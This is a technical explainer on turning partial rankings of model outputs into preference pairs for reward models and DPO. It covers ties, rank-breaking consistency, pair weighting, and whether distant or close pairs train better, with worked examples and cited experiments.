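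**A minimum score difference.** In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected four candidate replies for each turn of a maths tutoring conversation, one from a human tutor and three from language models. They scored each candidate by averaging the predicted chance that the student would answer correctly next with GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, both between 0 and 1. They kept every pair whose scores differed by more than 0.1. This gave 9,662 training pairs, about three of the six possible per turn, and 3,095 validation pairs.

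Scarlatos and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 to exclude unreliable pairs while keeping enough data. Chen and colleagues report that Llama 3's developers used a similar rule with verbal labels, training on pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better" and discarding pairs of similar responses.

A minimum difference requires scores, which the annotator's ranking doesn't provide, so a reward model or AI judge has to supply them. If its scores matched the hidden rewards, a minimum of 1.0 would remove four of the six pairs among the acceptable outputs and none of the cross-group pairs, so the developer would discard most of the ranking they had paid for. The rule also can't be expressed in tiers, because it removes A–B and B–D as too close but keeps A–D, which differs by 2.0.

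### Leaving out the unranked pairs or counting them as ties

All these rules start from the 18 pairs with an order. The developer still has to decide what to do with E–F, E–G and F–G.

Statisticians face a similar choice when they combine rankings from several judges, some of whom ranked only part of the list. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) describes three conventions. With E, F and G as the unranked outputs, they give the following results:

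| Convention | Pairs with an order | Ties | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unranked outputs as missing | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Tie them in last place | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Use only the order that the judge gave | 18 | 0 | 3 |

According to the paper, the right convention depends on what a missing judgement means in the data. Treating E, F and G as missing would be wrong here because the annotator read and rejected them. Tying them for last place correctly ranks them below D, but it also adds three judgements of equality that the annotator never made.

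*Ranking with Confidence* (2026) criticises counting a voter's unranked candidates as tied for last in elections. Under the Borda count, which awards points by position, this penalises those candidates and encourages voters to leave rivals off the ballot. A voter may leave candidates unranked because they don't know them, whereas the annotator has actively rejected E, F and G.

A partial ranking can also be represented as the set of all full rankings that agree with it, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) does for rankings with missing items. Seven outputs have 5,040 possible full rankings, but only six agree with the annotator's judgement, one for each order of E, F and G. If the annotator had ranked A to D and never seen the other three, 210 would agree.

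### Models that allow ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. A simple workaround is to count a tie as a win for each side. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, updates its ratings this way, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, gives ties their own probability. It assumes that people can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds some threshold α. If d is the first output's reward minus the second's, then

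P(first wins) = σ(d − α)

P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

When α is 0, ties disappear and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The Davidson model, which Zhao and colleagues used for their paintings, is instead designed so that allowing ties does not change the ratio of the two outputs' chances of winning, and the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of those chances.

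Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. They assumed that two equally good outputs tie half the time, which makes α about 1.1. Under that assumption, annotators who compared the rejected outputs would give these results:

| Pair | Difference in hidden reward | Rao–Kupper: first wins / tie / second wins | Davidson: first wins / tie / second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.5 | 35% / 48% / 17% | 32% / 49% / 19% |
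| F and G | 1.5 | 60% / 33% / 7% | 46% / 44% / 10% |
| E and G | 2.0 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |

A tie is a plausible label for E and F, but for E and G it would be wrong more often than right under either model.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of tied pairs on translation and summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They first trained on both kinds of pairs with standard DPO, using the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the chosen output. This produced worse translations than training on the clear pairs alone, and the results for summarization were similar.

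Labelling the ties as ties and using either of the new methods gave performance about as good as training on the clear pairs alone, and kept the model closer to the reference policy. The models also became better at recognising ties. In one comparison on new translations, classifying pairs by the rewards from standard DPO, trained only on clear pairs, was correct for 33% of the ties and 87% of the clear preferences. Training with ties and the Rao–Kupper model raised accuracy on ties to 72% but lowered accuracy on clear preferences to 75%.

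Other researchers have found similar benefits for reward models. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model for generated videos often gives tied videos clearly different scores, and that a version that allows ties keeps those differences near zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a model that doesn't allow ties also mismeasures the strength of people's preferences.

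### When "not judged" does not mean "equal"

The experiments by Chen and colleagues don't justify treating E, F and G as ties, because the translations treated as ties in those experiments were known to have nearly identical scores.

False ties can do more damage than you would expect from so few pairs. Suppose a reward model has recovered the hidden rewards exactly, so it scores E 2.0 above G. Labelling this pair as a tie pulls these scores together with a slope of 0.67 under the Rao–Kupper model and 0.23 under the Davidson model. A correct label of "E over G" would push them apart with a slope of only 0.12 under the Bradley–Terry model. In DPO, a tie teaches the model to keep the two outputs' relative probabilities as they were in the reference policy. The best policy for the hidden rewards makes E about seven times as likely as G, but the false tie would keep them equally likely.

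Leaving the three pairs out doesn't by itself teach a model that E is better than G, because both lose to the same four outputs. A reward model trained only on this prompt and free to set each score would give them the same score. But real reward models learn from many prompts. If E is incomplete and G is invented, the model may have learned from other prompts that incomplete answers are better than invented ones. Without a tie label, it can apply that lesson to E and G, but a false tie would push their scores together.

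Counting the failures as equal is reasonable if the developer has no preference among them. For example, the guidelines may treat all programs that fail a required test as equally useless.

Even a declared tie can be hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues studied three sets of votes on AI models' answers, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems predicted results 0.5–3% better on average when they ignored draws instead of moving the two models' ratings closer together. Draws were more common on very easy questions and had little to do with how close the models' ratings were. This finding is about rating models and applies less directly to scoring outputs, because two models of different ability can give equally good answers to an easy question, and a reward model should then score those answers equally.

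Developers can avoid much of the confusion by giving annotators separate options. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators comparing two responses could choose "Tie" if both were equally good, or "Both bad / cannot judge" if both were wrong or the annotator couldn't compare them reliably.

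## Why pairs from one ranking are not independent data

The partial ranking A > B > C > D | E, F, G yields 18 preference pairs, but the annotator made only one judgement. Many of the pairs follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the pair A–C adds no information.

An annotator can pick and order the best four of seven outputs in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 ways. Recording which one the annotator chose takes 9.7 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Eighteen independent yes-or-no labels could hold 18 bits. Even if the annotator can put the threshold anywhere, there are only 13,700 possible judgements, or 13.7 bits.

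One annotator mistake can also mislabel several pairs from the same ranking. If the annotator overlooks an invented fact in E and ranks E first, four labels are wrong (E over A, B, C and D).

The overlap can also make test results misleading. If a developer shuffles all pairs and sets some aside for testing, the model may train on A–B and B–C and then be tested on A–C. It can get A–C right by memorizing which texts won. Splitting the data by prompt or by some larger unit avoids this problem. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data.

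### How shuffled pairs made a reward model overfit

Ouyang and colleagues encountered this repetition in 2022 when they trained the reward model for InstructGPT. Each ranking of four to nine outputs gave 6 to 36 pairs, so about 33,000 training prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Their explanation is that each of K outputs appears in K − 1 pairs, so the model may adjust to the same text K − 1 separate times. In the example, A, B, C and D would each appear six times and E, F and G four times. The effect was like that of training for more than one pass over the data, which also tended to make their reward models overfit.

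They solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a training batch, with the loss

−(1 / number of pairs) × the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs

The model now updates once on all the annotator's judgments about a prompt. With this change, it no longer overfitted, and its accuracy on validation data improved greatly. The change also saves computation, because the model scores each output only once. Scoring the seven outputs takes seven runs of the model, while scoring the 18 pairs one at a time would take 36, two for each pair.

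Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine ranked outputs would count six times as much as one with four. The division matters for partial rankings even when every prompt has seven outputs. A prompt with six accepted outputs gives 21 pairs, while a prompt with one gives only 6, so without the division, prompts the model already answers well would have up to three and a half times the influence of those on which it mostly fails.

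Han and colleagues describe two common ways to collect preference data. Developers either generate two outputs per prompt and label that pair, or generate a few outputs and label every pair. Repeated updates are a problem only with the second method. Grouping each prompt's pairs prevents them, but the labels still come from one person's single reading of the prompt.

### A model of whole rankings

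The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from two outputs to any number. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives two equivalent descriptions of it. In one, the annotator picks the best output from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an output is proportional to e raised to its reward. In the other, the annotator perceives each output's reward with random error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, and sorts the outputs by perceived reward. With two outputs, both descriptions reduce to the Bradley–Terry model.

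When the annotator ranks p₁ to pₘ and leaves the rest without an order, the picking stops after m steps. The probability of the judgement is

P = ∏ₖ e^(r(pₖ)) / (sum of e^(r(y)) over every output y not yet picked at step k)

where k runs from 1 to m and the sum includes pₖ and all the unranked outputs. For the example:

| Step | Outputs left | Pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | A | 0.56 |
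| 2 | B, C, D, E, F, G | B | 0.47 |
| 3 | C, D, E, F, G | C | 0.54 |
| 4 | D, E, F, G | D | 0.72 |

The product is 0.10, so an annotator who names and orders the best four would produce this judgement only about one time in ten, even though it is the most likely of the 840 possible.

Under the model, the errors in pairs from one ranking are also strongly correlated. If annotators compared E with A, B, C and D in four separate judgments, E would win all four about once in 20,000 times. In a single Plackett–Luce ranking, E finishes above all four about once in 58 times, because one large overestimate of E is enough to put it first.

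Pairs that have no output in common are independent under this model. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this to extract K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, from a ranking of K items. A ranking of seven outputs gives three, such as A–E, B–F and C–G. But the paper cautions that this independence may be an artefact of the model, since a person who ranks several copies of the same two items is unlikely to judge each copy separately. An annotator who misunderstands the prompt will misjudge all seven outputs in the same way.

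The overlapping pairs still add some information beyond those three. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data can determine unknown quantities. By this measure, if seven outputs are equally good, naming and ordering the best four provides as much information about their rewards as 6.5 independent comparisons spread evenly over the 21 possible pairs. Ranking all seven is equivalent to 8.8 such comparisons. A developer who treats the 18 pairs from the top-four ranking as independent therefore counts nearly three times as much information as the data contain.

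A developer can train on the probability of the whole ranking without using pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this with splitting the ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT does. They assumed that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and that training changes only the last layer of the reward model. Under these assumptions, both methods find the true rewards given enough data, but the estimates from whole rankings vary less when the dataset is large. For smaller datasets, their guarantee is better for pairs, though they suspect this is because their proof for whole rankings is loose.

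### Which sets of pairs recover the true rewards

Statisticians call replacing a ranking with pairs "rank-breaking". A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. Some sets of pairs make the method inconsistent, so it estimates the wrong rewards however many rankings a developer collects.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), showed that estimates from all pairs in a full ranking are consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, as are estimates from comparing each of the top k items with everything below it. Estimates from neighbouring pairs alone are consistent only if all the items are equally good. Khetan and Oh summarise the general condition by saying that a rule that compares the item in some position with any lower item must compare it with all lower items. Azari Soufiani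 and colleagues did not use the Bradley–Terry loss to estimate rewards, but Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that essentially the same condition applies to that loss.

Keeping only pairs of neighbours distorts the estimated reward differences, because whether two outputs are neighbours depends on how the ranking came out. This happens even though the six pairs of neighbours in the example are enough to reconstruct the other twelve. Suppose many annotators rank just A, D and E. The hidden rewards of A and E differ by 3.5, so A should beat E 97% of the time. But in most rankings D lies between them, and the rule discards the pair. The A–E pairs that remain come disproportionately from unusual rankings, and A wins only 91% of them, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.3.

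Keeping only the top and bottom outputs of each ranking errs in the other direction. A then wins 99.6% of the recorded A–E pairs, which gives an estimated reward difference of 5.4. Zhao and Xia prove that this rule is inconsistent too. In both cases the estimated rewards are in the right order but have the wrong spacing, and the spacing determines how far a language model moves away from its reference policy.

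Comparing each pick with every remaining output avoids the bias because it preserves the odds of an annotator picking one output over another. For example, if the next pick is either A or E, the odds are 33 to 1 in favour of A, whatever else is on the list.

The condition can be applied to the selection rules for the example, provided the annotator always ranks four outputs:

| Rule | Consistent? | Reason |
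|---|---|---|
| All 18 pairs | Yes | A, B, C and D each meet everything below them |
| Best against every other | Yes | A meets everything below it |
| Best against a random other | Yes | Every lower output has the same chance of meeting A |
| Neighbours in rank | No | A meets only B, and B meets only C below it |
| Best-versus-worst | No | A never meets B, C or D |
| Top two against bottom two | No | A and B never meet C or D |
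| Score difference above 1.0 | Yes, if the scores come from elsewhere | The choice does not depend on the annotator's ranking |

As the last row suggests, the condition restricts only choices a developer makes based on the ranking. Zhao and Xia allow a developer to weight pairs by which outputs they contain, as long as a pair has the same weight whichever output wins and the weighted pairs still link all the outputs. Picking two outputs before asking for a label introduces no bias of this kind.

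Tiered rankings can bias the rewards even when a developer uses every pair that the ranking orders. Khetan and Oh allow an item to win a pair only if the ranking places every other item above or below it. In the ranking 3|12|45, output 3 meets this requirement, but outputs 1 and 2 don't, because neither is ranked above the other. The four pairs in which 1 or 2 beats 4 or 5 would therefore bias the rewards. In simulations where the ranked positions were scattered at random and the items between them had no order, a method that ignored this requirement kept a substantial error no matter how many rankings it received. The format with acceptable and unacceptable outputs avoids this bias because its only unordered group is at the bottom.

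Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested their results on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which the Plackett–Luce model doesn't fit well. Since the true scores were unknown, they used the estimates from all 5,000 rankings as a stand-in. Using all pairs came closer to those estimates than using only neighbouring pairs, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on the model being exactly right.

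### Does a quality threshold break the condition?

The 18 pairs meet the condition if the annotator has to rank exactly four outputs. In practice, the annotator ranks however many are acceptable, and that number depends on the quality of the outputs. Khetan and Oh assume that the form of the partial ranking is fixed in advance and leave outcome-dependent forms to future research.

Under the Plackett–Luce model, a fixed acceptance threshold does not bias the pairwise comparisons. Suppose the annotator perceives each output's quality with some error, accepts the outputs whose perceived quality is above the threshold, and ranks them by the same perceptions. Two outputs then have an order whenever the one that seems better is above the threshold. With Gumbel errors, the winner's perceived quality is independent of which output wins, so leaving out pairs in which both outputs fall below the threshold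 favours neither output.

This no longer holds if the annotator judges the outputs afresh in each step. Suppose the threshold is at a perceived quality of zero, and the annotator first accepts or rejects C and E, then forgets those impressions and ranks whatever is left. Even with many such judgements, the estimated difference between C and E would be about 2.8, while their hidden rewards differ by 2.0. The estimate is too high because E has to pass the threshold and then still win a new comparison. Asking for both steps in one sitting, with all the outputs in view, should reduce this effect.

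The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, Zhao and Xia prove that only the full set of equally weighted pairs is consistent. Leaving out the pairs E–F, E–G and F–G would then introduce some bias even with a fixed number of ranked outputs. Nobody knows which distribution best describes annotators' errors, so a developer can't rely on exact consistency in either case. Still, the bias from not ranking the failures against each other probably matters less than the bias from keeping only the neighbouring pairs or only the extremes.

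### How to weight the pairs

A consistent set of pairs can still waste information. Picking A from seven outputs produces six pairs, while picking D from the last four produces three. If all pairs have equal weight, the choice of A counts twice as much as the choice of D.

Khetan and Oh instead divide the weight of each pair by the number of outputs below the winner. A's six pairs get a weight of 1/6 each, B's five get 1/5, C's four get 1/4 and D's three get 1/3, so each decision counts once. In their simulations, each user saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked only the best few. Estimates from these weighted pairs were as accurate as those from the probability of the whole ranking, while estimates from equally weighted pairs were less accurate.

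The weights change what a reward model learns first. The next table shows how strongly each method pushes an output's score up or down while the model still gives every output the same score. The figures are relative to the push on A.

| Output | Equal weights | Khetan and Oh's weights | Whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
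| D | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| E, F and G (each) | −0.67 | −0.95 | −0.89 |

Khetan and Oh's weights and the whole-ranking method both raise D's score from the start, which suits an output that the annotator accepted.

The weights also affect how much each prompt counts relative to the others. A full ranking of nine outputs has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, but only about 3.2 times as much information if the outputs are equally good. Counting every pair equally therefore gives the longer ranking too much weight, while InstructGPT's loss gives both prompts the same weight. Khetan and Oh's weights add up to the number of decisions in each ranking, eight and three, and that ratio of about 2.7 is the closest to the difference in information. A developer may still prefer equal weight per prompt, so that training doesn't neglect the prompts with few ranked outputs.

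No weighting can make up for the lack of data on outputs that annotators rarely rank. In the same simulations, ranking only the top items left larger errors in the scores of weak items than spreading the ranked positions over the whole list. A reward model trained on partial rankings will probably be less precise about failures for the same reason.

### A small experiment with sonnets

The theory suggests that extra pairs from the same prompts help less than their number implies. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found no benefit from such pairs in one experiment. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. After ordinary training on the poems, they applied DPO with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen output and a continuation by the model as the rejected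 one.

The pairs were built in three ways, and the results were measured by chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short strings of characters a text shares with the original.

| Preference pairs | Prompts | Best chrF | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97, all used in the earlier training | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65, none used in the earlier training | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65, with five rejected outputs each | 41.46 | 0 |

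With 325 pairs, the model performed best before DPO began. Feng and Yang suggest that training was unstable because the same few prompts kept recurring with slightly different rejected outputs.

The experiment proves very little. The evaluation used only 12 poems, and the starting model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across sampling seeds, so both gains are no larger than chance variation. Using five times as many pairs also meant five times as many updates in each pass, so the number of updates could explain the result just as well as the narrow choice of prompts. Shakespeare's lines always won, so the pairs don't come from an annotator's ranking. Feng and Yang also didn't test whether grouping the pairs by prompt would have helped.

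Another of their experiments shows a clearer benefit from variety, though it used labelled examples instead of rankings. They trained the same model to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. In about 14 minutes of training, two passes over 283,000 examples gave an accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 83.3% for ten passes over a tenth as many.

### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

Suppose annotators have time to read 36 outputs, which the developer could spread over many prompts or concentrate on a few. The table compares three plans, assuming that annotators rank every output and that the outputs for each prompt are equally good.

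| Outputs per prompt | Prompts | Pairs | Equivalent independent comparisons | Decisions needed to sort them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 9 | 54 | 34.5 | Up to 45 |
| 9 | 4 | 144 | 49.4 | Up to 76 |

Going from two outputs per prompt to nine gives eight times as many pairs per output read, but only 2.7 times as much information. Ranking several outputs per prompt is therefore more efficient if reading takes most of the annotators' time, especially when the prompt is long, such as a document to summarise, because the annotator reads it only once. If deciding takes longer than reading, the advantage disappears, because each decision gives less information as the number of outputs grows. With two outputs per prompt, a decision gives as much information as one independent comparison, but with four it gives about 0.77 as much and with nine about 0.65.

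However, these figures measure only how well the data determine the rewards of the outputs that annotators ranked. A reward model has to score outputs for prompts it has never seen, and the third plan's four prompts can't cover many kinds of request. The second plan's nine rankings of four outputs also limit the damage if an annotator misunderstands a prompt, which would spoil six pairs instead of the 36 in the third plan.

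Long lists are also hard for people to rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options. Annotators may manage more options in the partial format, where they don't have to order the failures.

Once each prompt has around four to seven outputs, a developer should usually add new prompts rather than more outputs, provided new prompts are easy to find. When suitable prompts are scarce, as in a specialised medical or legal task, collecting more outputs per prompt is the only way to get more information from them. The developer should still judge the dataset's size by its prompts and rankings, not its pairs.

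## The case for favouring distant pairs

Several common selection rules keep pairs whose outputs differ widely in quality and drop the close ones. The argument for these rules is that annotators mislabel close pairs more often and that wrong labels harm the model. It also assumes that inaccurate scores can still put two very different outputs in the right order, while a small error can reverse two similar ones. If these claims are true, a distant pair should teach the model more than a close one.

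### Five meanings of distance

Two outputs can be far apart by one measure and close by another, as two pairs from the example show.

| Measure of distance | A and D | D and G |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the annotator's ranking | 3 | 1 |
| On opposite sides of the acceptability threshold | No | Yes |
| Gap in a judge's scores, if these match the hidden rewards | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Gap in the trained model's implicit reward when DPO begins | 0 | 0 |
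| Difference in text | Unknown | Unknown |

The annotator placed B and C between A and D but nothing between D and G, so D and G are neighbours in the ranking even though their hidden rewards differ by much more than those of A and D. Ranks can mislead in the same way even when every output is ranked. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The top two images are one rank apart, as are the bottom two, but the gap in score is 40 times as large for the top two.

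The threshold also doesn't reliably separate distant pairs from close ones. D and E are on opposite sides of it, but their hidden rewards differ by only 1.5, which is less than the difference between A and D.

Developers usually measure distance by a judge's scores, but these can hide differences too. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, criticise earlier methods for scoring a response only by how many constraints, such as a word limit or a required ending, it satisfies. If an instruction has six constraints, one response may satisfy the first three and another the last three. Both score three, although they differ on every constraint. The researchers instead measure distance by the number of constraints on which the responses differ, which is six in this example.

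The trained model's implicit reward gap starts at zero for every pair and changes during training.

Differences in text may have little to do with preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on stored memories about the person and the other did not. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 that differed most in content. Participants still judged the two answers "about the same" in 148 of 821 cases, and the researchers counted only 291 as clear preferences.

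### Do annotators mislabel close pairs more often?

The Bradley–Terry model implies that annotators label distant pairs more accurately than close ones. If annotators judged each pair in the example separately, they would label 94% of the cross-group pairs correctly on average, but only 73% of the pairs among acceptable outputs.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume more generally that the chance of a correct label is 50% for equal rewards and rises with the difference, but need not follow the logistic function. They then work out a special case in which the rewards of a model's responses are normally distributed and the chance of a correct label is σ(β × the reward difference), where β measures the annotators' ability. They report that annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly when β² times the variance of the rewards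 is 1. (Their formula gives 72.5%. It gives 67.5% if the variance is instead that of the difference between two rewards.) By their figures, the share rises to 84.3% when the variance is ten times as large. More varied responses can therefore improve the labels as much as better annotators can.

These figures follow from the assumption and don't test it. Some evidence comes from human judgments. In the study of summaries, two people agreed more often when one system was clearly worse. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then dropped the "slightly better" labels from the data for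 their reward model.

The two rates are based on only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Even among the clear preferences, about a quarter did not recur. Dropping slight preferences probably removes some noise, but here it also discarded more than half of the 673 judgements in which a participant preferred one answer.

A wider gap in scores doesn't always make a preference label more reliable. When a program can measure quality exactly, as with the length of a delivery route, the label is correct no matter how small the difference is. A judge with a consistent bias, for instance towards long answers, can give two outputs very different scores and still choose the wrong one.

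### How much harm does a wrong label do?

Suppose a reward model has already recovered the hidden rewards. Training on the correct label "C over D" then widens the gap between its scores for C and D with a slope of 0.38, while training on the wrong label "D over C" narrows it with a slope of 0.62. Annotators give the correct label 62% of the time and the wrong one 38% of the time, so the effects cancel on average. Without the wrong labels, training would keep pushing the scores apart, and the reward model would not learn that C is only slightly better.

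Wrong labels do harm when a pair has too few labels for the errors to average out. For a 95% chance that the majority of labels order C and D correctly, a developer needs more than 40 independent labels, while five are enough for D and E and one for A and G. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so a flexible model can easily learn a wrong label for C and D as if it were a real preference.

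Wrong labels are much rarer on distant pairs, but each one does more damage. If an annotator puts G ahead of A, the slope is 0.996, so the mistake changes the scores more than a mistake about C and D would.

Sun, Shen and Ton tested how wrong labels affect reward models. They used a strong reward model in place of annotators and added random errors to between 5% and 38% of its labels. The Bradley–Terry reward models got worse as the errors increased. A simpler classifier, which learned to predict whether each response would win from that response alone, declined less. The Bradley–Terry models did better than the classifier only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The harm from wrong labels on close pairs therefore depends partly on the training method.

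The translation experiments with tied pairs also support the premise. Under standard DPO, adding pairs with nearly equal scores to pairs with a clear preference made the translations worse.

### Does a larger gap survive estimation errors?

Pukdee and colleagues prove that a model orders two outputs correctly whenever the error in its estimate of their reward gap is smaller than the true gap. If a reward model's gap estimates are off by up to 0.8, it will always put D ahead of E, because their hidden rewards differ by 1.5, but it may reverse C and D, which differ by only 0.5.

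Distant pairs are easier for a model to get right at test time, whatever pairs it was trained on. This doesn't imply that training on distant pairs gives better estimates of close ones.

Pukdee and colleagues showed the benefit of larger gaps in the target rewards in an experiment with 16 artificial items. They defined a true score for every combination of context and response. In a second version, they kept the order of the responses for each context but spaced their scores evenly, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. They generated preference pairs from each version, trained a small neural network on each set and measured how many of all possible pairs it ordered correctly.

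The network learned the evenly spaced scores more accurately than the original ones, especially for pairs whose original scores were closest. This advantage shrank as the number of training pairs increased.

If the seven hidden rewards were evenly spaced over the same range, each step would be 0.92. Annotators would then choose C over D 71% of the time instead of 62%. But the gap between D and E would shrink from 1.5 to 0.92, so even spacing would make the closest pairs easier to tell apart and some others harder. More importantly, the experiment changed the true scores, whereas selecting distant pairs does not change people's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how developers could increase the gaps directly.

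Their test on real data shows that large gaps aren't enough. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses to general instructions.

| Training data | Average gap in the reward model's scores | Test pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 82.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 74.0% |
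| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 78.4% |

The model trained on SHP had the smallest gaps but the second-highest accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity, a measure of how well the compared pairs determine the reward differences that matter at test time. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which are less useful for judging responses to general instructions.

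### Experiments with distant and close pairs

Chen, Lin and colleagues compared distant and close pairs directly in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing random noise. For each prompt, they generated four images, giving six possible pairs, and scored the images with ImageReward, a reward model for images. They then ran DPO with only the pair with the largest score gap, only the pair with the smallest, or all six.

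Training on the largest-gap pairs was fastest and gave the best final performance. The smallest-gap pairs led to slow improvement, and using all six pairs gave a result in between. Adding the other five pairs for each prompt therefore gave a worse result than using the most distant pair alone.

Label noise may not fully explain this. Chen, Lin and colleagues assume that ImageReward's rankings always match human preferences, in which case even the closest pairs are labelled correctly. Either ImageReward misranks similar images, or close pairs are less useful for some other reason. With only four images per prompt, even the most distant pair is not very extreme, so the result may change with many samples.

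Huang and colleagues compared three training sets of 5,000 pairs each. They sampled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and another language model checked each response against every constraint in the instruction. The two responses in each pair differed in score by at least three constraints in the first set, exactly two in the second and exactly one in the third. They tested the trained models on SysBench and Multi-IF, two benchmarks for following instructions over several turns of conversation.

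| Score gap in the training pairs | SysBench: constraints satisfied | SysBench: instructions satisfied in full | Multi-IF: accuracy in first turn | Multi-IF: accuracy in third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 83.2% | 69.9% | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Exactly 2 | 82.9% | 70.3% | 75.5% | 59.8% |
| Exactly 1 | 80.9% | 67.7% | 75.1% | 59.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger gaps are better, but the first two sets score almost the same on SysBench, so the main benefit there comes from avoiding gaps of one. On Multi-IF, the set with the largest gaps leads by 1 to 1.5 points, and the other two differ by less than that.

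They attribute the results to mistakes in checking the constraints. A single wrong verdict can erase a gap of one, while erasing a gap of three takes three wrong verdicts. This fits the SysBench results well, because the risk of an erased gap falls sharply when the gap grows from one to two.

Sun, Shen and Ton also varied the distance between responses. They generated ten responses to each prompt, scored them with a strong reward model, and built one set of pairs from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and the worst. They added simulated annotation errors to the labels, trained reward models on the results, and used those models to pick the best of 500 new responses. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to choose better responses, and pairs of the best and worst responses were much more useful for training.

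They also found that two randomly chosen responses had an average score gap similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary sampling may produce mostly close pairs.

Other results favour close pairs. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier β-DPO results for data with low and high reward gaps. Low-gap data gave a higher win rate at all three settings of β, the strength of DPO's penalty. The lead was large when β was 0.1 (43% against 7%) but small when it was 0.5 (33% against 31%).

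Their own experiment used SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference policy. SimPO subtracts a fixed target margin from the implicit reward gap, so training pushes the chosen output further ahead of the rejected one. When they lowered the margin from 6 to 1, the win rate on low-gap data rose from 3.2% to 49.5%, while on high-gap data it stayed between 30% and 32%. They used different values of β for the two kinds of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. But it shows that results on close pairs can depend heavily on the training settings, so a developer who tests only one setting could wrongly conclude that close pairs are useless.

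### Making pairs more distant

A developer can widen the gap between two existing responses instead of searching for a more distant pair. Huang and colleagues do this by rewriting the instruction so that the chosen response satisfies all of it. Suppose an instruction has six constraints, and one response satisfies constraints 1 to 4 while another satisfies 4 to 6. The first satisfies only one more constraint than the second, and the pair could teach the model to ignore constraints 5 and 6, which only the rejected response satisfies. Huang and colleagues reverse those two constraints, for example by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words". The chosen response now satisfies all six constraints and the rejected one satisfies only constraint 4, so the gap grows from one to five.

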